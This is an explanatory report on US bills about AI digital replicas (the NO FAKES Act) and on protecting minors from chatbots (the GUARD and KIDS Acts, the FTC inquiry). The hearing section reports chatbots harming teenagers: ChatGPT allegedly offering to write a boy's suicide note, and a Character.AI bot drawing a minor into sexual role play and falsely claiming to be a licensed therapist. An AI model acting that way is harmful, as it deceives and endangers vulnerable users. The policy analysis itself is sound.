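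Under the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a substitute text by Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Marsha Blackburn, every person would own a property right in digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. While alive, they could license this right but not sell it, and creditors could not take it in a bankruptcy. A licence could last at most ten years and would have to be in writing, with a reasonably specific description of the planned uses. A young singer, for example, could not sign away her voice for life in one vague clause. A minor's licence would need a court's approval and could last at most five years, or until the minor turned 18 if that came sooner. These limits would not apply where a union agreement deals with digital replicas.

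The right would pass to a person's heirs for ten years after death. They could renew it five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they showed recent authorised public use of the voice or likeness. Having an old recording on sale would count, so a famous singer's estate could probably keep the right for the full 70 years, while most families would lose it after ten.

Under this bill, someone would be liable for making a replica available to the public without permission if they knew it was unauthorized or deliberately avoided finding out. Making a replica in private would not break the law, but labeling a public one as AI would not be a defense.

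The makers of AI tools would be liable only in narrower circumstances. The maker of a general voice generator would not be liable, even if some customers misused it. A maker would be liable if its product's main purpose was to copy "a specifically identified individual" without permission, if the product had little other commercial use, or if the maker advertised it for such copying. An app sold as a way to sing like Drake would clearly be covered, but a nudify app that works on anyone's photograph probably would not be, because it is not designed around a particular person.

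### A cloned song

If a producer cloned a living singer's voice, as the producer of "Heart on My Sleeve" did, and uploaded a new song to a video site, both the singer and her record company could sue under the NO FAKES bill, which extends the right to sue to companies with exclusive recording contracts. The company would not first have to find a copied sample in the song, as Universal had to.

The fixed damages depend on who the defendant is:

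| Defendant | Fixed damages for the song |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to follow the removal rules | $25,000 |
| An online service that made no such effort | $5,000 for each copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 |

If the producer uploaded the song himself, he would owe $5,000 however many people heard it. A site that removed the song promptly after a valid notice and met the bill's other conditions would owe nothing. A site that ignored the notice and made no good-faith effort to follow the removal rules would owe $5,000 per play, reaching $50,000 after ten plays and the $750,000 cap after 150. Plays before the notice probably would not count, because the site is not liable until it receives one. On a large site, a popular song could get 150 plays in less than a minute,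 so the penalty for such a song is in practice a flat $750,000.

Any defendant could owe more than the fixed sum if the singer's actual losses plus the defendant's profits exceeded it. For example, a producer who made a $40,000 profit from the song could owe that plus the singer's losses, instead of $5,000. The court could also award punitive damages for willful violations.

The NO FAKES Act would also help Anna, since a realistic sex video of her is a digital replica. Mark would owe her fixed damages of $5,000, far less than under the DEFIANCE Act, but she could also sue a platform that ignored her notice. Section 230 would not protect the platform, because the bill's text classifies it as intellectual property law.

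### Notices, counter-notices and state law

The removal procedure resembles the one for copyright. The singer or her representative sends the platform a signed notice that identifies her and the song, shows where it is, and states a good-faith belief that the song is unauthorised and that no exception applies. The platform must remove the song as soon as is "technologically and practically feasible", with no 48-hour deadline. Sites built around user uploads must also remove later uploads that match the song's digital fingerprint. This goes further than the TAKE IT DOWN Act, under which a victim may have to report each new upload.

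Anyone entitled to send a notice could also ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the uploader. They would have to swear that they wanted the name only to protect rights under the Act, but no judge would have to review the claim first.

The producer could send a counter-notice, an option Blackburn and Coons added to the bill in 2026. He would have to sign it on paper in front of a notary, give his contact details, explain under penalty of perjury why the removal was a mistake, and agree that a federal court could hear a case against him. The platform could then choose whether to restore the material, but would have to wait at least 14 days before doing so. Copyright law, by contrast, pressures platforms to restore material after a counter-notice.

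A person who knowingly lied in a notice or counter-notice would owe at least $25,000. Failing to consider the exceptions in good faith would count as a knowing lie.

The NO FAKES Act would override some state laws. Its sponsors describe it as preempting future state laws on digital replicas (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*), but the bill's wording is a little narrower. It would displace state claims only over replicas in "an expressive work", such as a song or film, and would spare claims that state law already allowed on 2 January 2025, as well as state statutes on sexual and election-related replicas. Tennessee could keep its 2024 law protecting singers' voices, but a state that passed a similar law a year later would lose much of it. The DEFIANCE Act would leave states free to give victims equal or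 greater protection.

### Satire and political speech

Ted Cruz objected to the NO FAKES Act on 30 September 2026 and again on 17 November. He and the sponsors disagree about satire and political speech, and two civil-liberties groups share his concern. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that the 2025 version would force platforms to filter uploads and let people unmask anonymous speakers merely by making an accusation. It also argued that the exceptions do little to help someone who has to go to court to use them. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression has argued that the bill would discourage parody and commentary that the First Amendment protects.

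The sponsors reply that the bill already has exceptions based on the First Amendment, and that the new counter-notice further protects free speech. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Maria Salazar (2026), Blackburn argued that AI should not give "scammers and online predators a free pass". The performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the Recording Industry Association of America support the bill. The association's head, Mitch Glazier, says it offers protection "while securing freedom of expression", according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026).

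The exceptions are fairly broad. They cover replicas in genuine news, public affairs and sports coverage if the replica is the subject of the coverage or materially relevant to it. They also cover documentaries and biographical works, including partly fictional ones, unless the replica gives the false impression that the real person took part. Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody qualify only if they are "bona fide" and the use is "consistent with the public interest". None of the exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas. Nonprofit libraries and schools have separate exemptions.

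An anonymous comedian who posts a realistic video of a senator singing about an unpopular vote would have a good chance in court. The satire exception, unlike the one for documentaries, does not require her to avoid a false impression that the senator took part. Her defense is weakest on the public-interest condition, under which a judge could decide whether the joke was worthwhile. An attack ad in which a fake version of a candidate says something the real one never said is harder to defend, because the exceptions do not mention political speech as such, and the campaign that ran it would have to show that the ad was genuine criticism.

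But the senator's staff would go to the platform first. If the platform removed the video ten days before an election, the comedian could not get it restored until after the vote. To request that, she would have to find a notary and give up her anonymity, and the platform could still refuse. The critics are right about this stage. The $25,000 penalty should discourage the staff from sending a careless notice, but the comedian would have to sue to collect it. She would also face the same penalty if she sent a counter-notice without considering in good faith whether the satire exception applied. It is awkward for Cruz to make this criticism, since his own TAKE IT DOWN Act has neither a counter-notice nor a penalty for false requests, though it covers only intimate images, which are seldom political satire.

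A platform that left the comedian's video up would also be taking a risk. The bill limits a platform to paying actual damages if it reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica. That would help with a human impressionist but not with the comedian's video, which plainly is a replica. If the platform left the video up because it reasonably thought it was satire, and a court disagreed, it could owe the full fixed damages. Extending the limit to platforms that reasonably believed an exception applied would give them less reason to remove satire. It would do singers little harm, because few people would mistake an ordinary cloned song for a parody.

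## Protecting minors from companion chatbots: the hearings, the FTC inquiry and the bills

Parents who testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September 2025 blamed months of private conversation with chatbots for harm to their children. Neither the DEFIANCE Act nor the NO FAKES Act would have helped them, because nobody had copied their children's faces or voices.

### What the parents told the Senate

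Matthew Raine's son Adam started using ChatGPT for homework and died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. Raine testified that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam, six times as often as Adam had, and had offered to write his suicide note. Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, said that Character.AI's bots had drawn her son into sexual role play and that one had falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She said that when he confided that he was thinking of suicide, the bot never told him that it was not human or that he should talk to a person. A Texas mother testifying as Jane Doe said that her autistic son had begun to harm himself after he started using Character.AI.

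Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told the senators that adolescents are unusually sensitive to approval and that a bot which always agrees with them deprives them of practice with real disagreements. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families, wanted companies to keep AI companions away from minors altogether.

The chat logs are good evidence of what the chatbots wrote but weaker evidence of why a child died. In its November 2025 response to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, argued that he had broken its terms of use, and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI had announced on the day of the hearing that it would estimate users' ages, and it introduced parental controls later that month. In November 2025, Character.AI went further and stopped under-18s from holding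 open-ended conversations with its characters.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's lawsuit proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the bot's words as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The terms are not public. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will use Garcia's case to decide whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes.

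Doe also objected to Character.AI's argument that the terms of service her son accepted at 15 sent the family's case to private arbitration and capped the company's liability at $100. The same subcommittee took up arbitration on 17 November 2026, at a hearing on the gaming platform Roblox. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley of Missouri, and its senior Democrat, Richard Durbin of Illinois, had introduced a bill the day before to stop arbitration clauses from applying when a minor is harmed online. Myriam Gilles, a law professor, told the panel that new rights to sue do no good if companies can divert the cases into private arbitration. Roblox replied that its legal position on arbitration had no bearing on how safe its platform was.

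### How many teenagers use companions

Advocates cite Common Sense Media's survey of April and May 2025 more than any other. The group asked 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 about "digital friends or characters" rather than homework helpers or voice assistants. Of these teenagers, 72% had tried one and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third of the users found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends.

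Common Sense Media's 72% figure includes anyone who tried a companion even once, and the group campaigns for a ban. In autumn 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 1,458 teenagers about chatbots of any kind. It found that 64% used them and 12% had turned to one for emotional support or advice.

Neither survey can show whether AI companions make teenagers lonelier or more depressed. Respondents answered each survey only once, and lonely teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion. Researchers would have to follow the same children for years to find out which came first. The KIDS Act would have the National Institutes of Health run such a study over four years, so the results would probably arrive around 2031 even if the bill became law immediately.

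### The FTC's inquiry

Five days before the September hearing, the FTC announced 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (maker of Character.AI), Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commissioners approved the orders 3–0. The FTC asked how each company tests its chatbots for harm to children before and after release, enforces its age limits, designs and approves characters, and handles the personal information that users reveal. It also asked how each company makes money from engagement. That may be the most useful question, because a company that earns more the longer a child stays has a reason to make its bot affectionate and hard to leave. According to PPC Land, the companies had 45 days to respond.

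The FTC can't fine anyone or order product changes through a 6(b) study, although the answers could lead it to open a case. It has no deadline for publishing a report and had apparently released no findings by early December 2026. The agency's earlier 6(b) study of social media and video streaming began in December 2020 and led to a report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

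The FTC's 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic are separate from its 6(b) inquiry, in which Anthropic did not receive an order. CBS News reported in October, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. The investigation, which could end in a lawsuit, concerns safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies in general rather than companions for children.

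### The GUARD Act

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act six weeks after the hearing. The Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026 as parents of dead and injured children watched, according to Hawley's office. A House version, the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), appeared the same day. The Senate bill has been on the calendar since 11 May, with no known floor vote by early December.

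As amended in committee, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) requires proof of age only from users of AI companions. The first version would have required it from every user of every general chatbot. A chatbot is a companion if it simulates a lasting relationship or an emotional interaction with the user and also meets one of two conditions. Either it keeps expressing affection or responds to the user's emotional disclosures, or it has a persistent persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity". The bill does not cover an airline's booking bot that can discuss only flights.

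On the day the law took effect, companion apps would have to freeze every existing account until its owner proved they were an adult. An app could check a government ID, rely on a bank, app store or phone operating system that had already checked one, or use any other commercially reasonable method. Asking for a birth date would not be enough. The app would have to repeat the check periodically and collect no more data than necessary, and it could not sell or share that data. It would have to shut out anyone the check identified as under 18, even with a parent's permission.

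The bill's other rules apply to general chatbots too. A chatbot would have to tell users at the start of every conversation that it is not human, and could not claim to be a licensed professional such as a doctor or therapist. It would also have to state regularly that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

The bill would also create two new federal crimes for companies, each punishable by a fine of up to $250,000 per offence but no prison term. The first is offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The second applies the same standard to a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors into suicide, self-harm or imminent violence. The second crime originally covered users of any age and a bot that merely "encourages" suicide. Under the new wording, prosecutors would find it difficult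 to win a case like Adam Raine's, because they would have to argue that offering to write a suicide note amounts to inducing a suicide, and that the company had at least recklessly ignored such behaviour.

The US attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation of the age and disclosure rules. State attorneys general could only ask a court to order compliance, and families would get no new right to sue.

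### The chatbot rules in the KIDS Act

The KIDS Act, whose text is in the Congressional Record (2026), applies the same rules to all consumer chatbots, whether or not they act as companions. The rules apply only when the provider knows, or should know, that the user is a minor.

| | GUARD Act | KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a minor | Under 18 | Under 17 |
| Companion apps | Closed to minors | Open to minors |
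| Age check | Required for companions | Not required for chatbots |
| Notice that the bot is AI | Every conversation, for all users | A minor's first conversation, and whenever the minor asks |
| If a minor mentions suicide | No set response | Bot gives details of a crisis hotline |
| Long sessions | No rule | Bot suggests a break after three continuous hours |
| Takes effect | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |

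Providers would also need reasonable policies on sexual exploitation, gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol. That list omits suicide, self-harm and emotional dependence, the main subjects of the parents' testimony. The bill's only measure on suicide is the hotline. OpenAI says in its defence that ChatGPT urged Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If so, ChatGPT was already doing roughly what the bill would require, which suggests the requirement may achieve little.

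The KIDS Act does have stronger enforcement in one respect. The FTC could seek fines for a first violation, and state attorneys general could sue for damages on behalf of their residents.

### A 15-year-old opens two apps

Suppose Leo, who is 15, downloads an app that offers him a girlfriend called Maya, a chatbot that remembers his day and tells him it loves him. Maya is plainly an AI companion, so the GUARD Act would require the app to verify that Leo was an adult before letting him chat with Maya, and he would be turned away. He might get in with his father's credit card, but the company would probably still have complied with the law if the app's checks were otherwise reasonable.

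Under the KIDS Act, Leo could talk to Maya every evening. If the company knew or should have known his age, the app would have to tell him once that she was AI, and again if he asked. It would also have to suggest a break, but only after a longer unbroken session, so he would not see the suggestion if he stopped after two hours and came back later. If he had entered a birth date that made him 19 and nothing in his conversations suggested he was younger, these rules would not apply.

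The next day Leo opens a general chatbot for help with chemistry. Under the GUARD Act, it would tell him that it was AI but would not check his age. Then he starts telling it each night how lonely he is, and it replies warmly and remembers what he said. It is now responding to "emotional disclosures", and a court could find that it simulates an emotional interaction. That would make it a companion, and the company should have verified his age before he began. The company could avoid the problem by verifying every user's age or by making the bot steer conversations away from feelings. Steering away might prevent dependence, but it could also harm a lonely boy who is confiding in the bot.

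This uncertainty matters because Adam Raine used a general chatbot, not a companion app. The ban would cover cases like his only under a broad reading of the definition, which would bring back much of the universal age check that the committee removed. Congress could avoid this tradeoff by applying the companion rules to a particular mode or account, not the whole product, but the bill's text does not clearly do so.

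### A duty of care and stronger state laws

The House's KIDS Act reached the Senate on 13 July 2026 (U.S. Congress, *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act*, 2026). Blumenthal had already called the revised bill "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). The main dispute is over a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would impose one on platforms for harms including depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The House bill would instead require "reasonable policies" on a shorter list of dangers.

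Critics of the duty say platforms would delete lawful posts about difficult subjects to protect themselves. K-12 Dive reported that the Center for Democracy & Technology called the duty "likely unconstitutional" and warned that the resulting censorship would hurt LGBTQ+ and disabled teenagers most. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the bill's sponsor, said "we don't believe you" to companies that call its safeguards too complicated.

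The House put its chatbot rules in the same package as its social media rules, so the chatbot rules are stalled until the two chambers agree about social media. The dispute has little to do with chatbots. Senator Ted Cruz described the Senate bill as covering social media, online games, messaging and video streaming.

The parties have largely settled their other dispute, over state law. In March, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House committee, accused Republicans of giving "Big Tech a giant gift" on preemption, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026). He supported the June compromise, under which federal law would override only conflicting state laws and states could still protect minors more strongly. Roll Call quotes Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, who fears that the bill would still shield companies from families' lawsuits.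 The bill partly addresses her concern by preserving state tort and product liability claims, although a company could still tell a jury that it had followed the federal rules.

The KIDS Act and the GUARD Act differ in how they treat state laws such as California's law on companion chatbots. Since January 2026, that law has required break reminders for minors every three hours and has let injured users sue. The KIDS Act would leave both provisions in place. The GUARD Act expressly preserves state laws "at least as protective" as itself, and a company could argue that California's law is less protective because it lets minors use companion chatbots. That argument is not very strong, because the bill does not say that weaker laws are void.

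State laws may matter more than either bill for some time. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes states as acting where Congress has not. But a separate Senate draft on AI safety would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Its effect on children would depend on whether it left laws like California's in place.

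### Age checks, privacy and speech

To keep minors out, a companion app has to check every user's age. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects that the GUARD Act's methods for doing this still depend on a person's real identity, and that millions of Americans lack a current government ID or an account at a major bank. Some adults would stop using these services rather than link their name to intimate conversations. The bill's limits on collecting and sharing data would reduce the risk of exposure, but they can't prevent a breach.

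The KIDS Act does not explicitly require chatbot companies to check users' ages, but it may lead them to do so. Joe Mullin of the same foundation argued, according to Roll Call, that companies will start collecting proof of age because they would be liable for users they should have known were minors. The bill states that it does not require companies to collect new information about age. This weakens his argument, but a company worried about liability may still do more than the law requires.

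Supporters of age checks can point to a 2025 Supreme Court decision upholding a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify ages. Cruz cited the decision when the Commerce Committee considered a similar bill in August 2026. It is less helpful for the GUARD Act because the Texas law covered material that minors have no constitutional right to see, whereas most of what a companion chatbot writes is ordinary conversation. In 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had not shown that the games caused harm. The GUARD Act's sponsors would face the same demand for evidence, and surveys that cannot separate cause from effect would not meet it. The sponsors could reply that a product that simulates love for a particular child differs from a game sold to everyone, and that the bill regulates how the product behaves rather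 than what it may discuss.

A ban would also take companions away from teenagers who use them harmlessly. In the Common Sense Media survey, 39% of users said they had practiced social skills with a companion and then used them with real people, though this is self-reported and not a measured improvement. The GUARD Act makes no exception for teenagers who use companions this way, even at 17 with their parents' approval.

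Cruz voted for the GUARD Act, according to the Miami Herald, but his own CHATBOT Act would leave the decision to parents. It would require their consent before a teenager opened an account, let them supervise the account, and require the company to alert them if a child on a linked family account appeared suicidal, as he explained in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The committee approved the bill on 5 August along with Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors and limit how long a chatbot can keep information about them. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) notes that the committee removed the private right of action from Markey's bill. Other Senate proposals include the SAFE KIDS Act and a bill by Andy Kim and Jon Husted that would stop chatbots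 from engaging children romantically.

The debate over chatbot memory shows why it is difficult to choose between parental control and a ban. Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, reports that Cruz wanted parents to be able to extend a chatbot's memory, because a bot that remembers a child's mistakes is a better language tutor. Senator Maria Cantwell replied that unlimited memory was risky for children. Both are right, since the same feature lets a companion bot remember what keeps a child talking. Parental control would keep the tutoring benefit, but it depends on a parent noticing what is going on, and the children in the most trouble may not have a parent who does.
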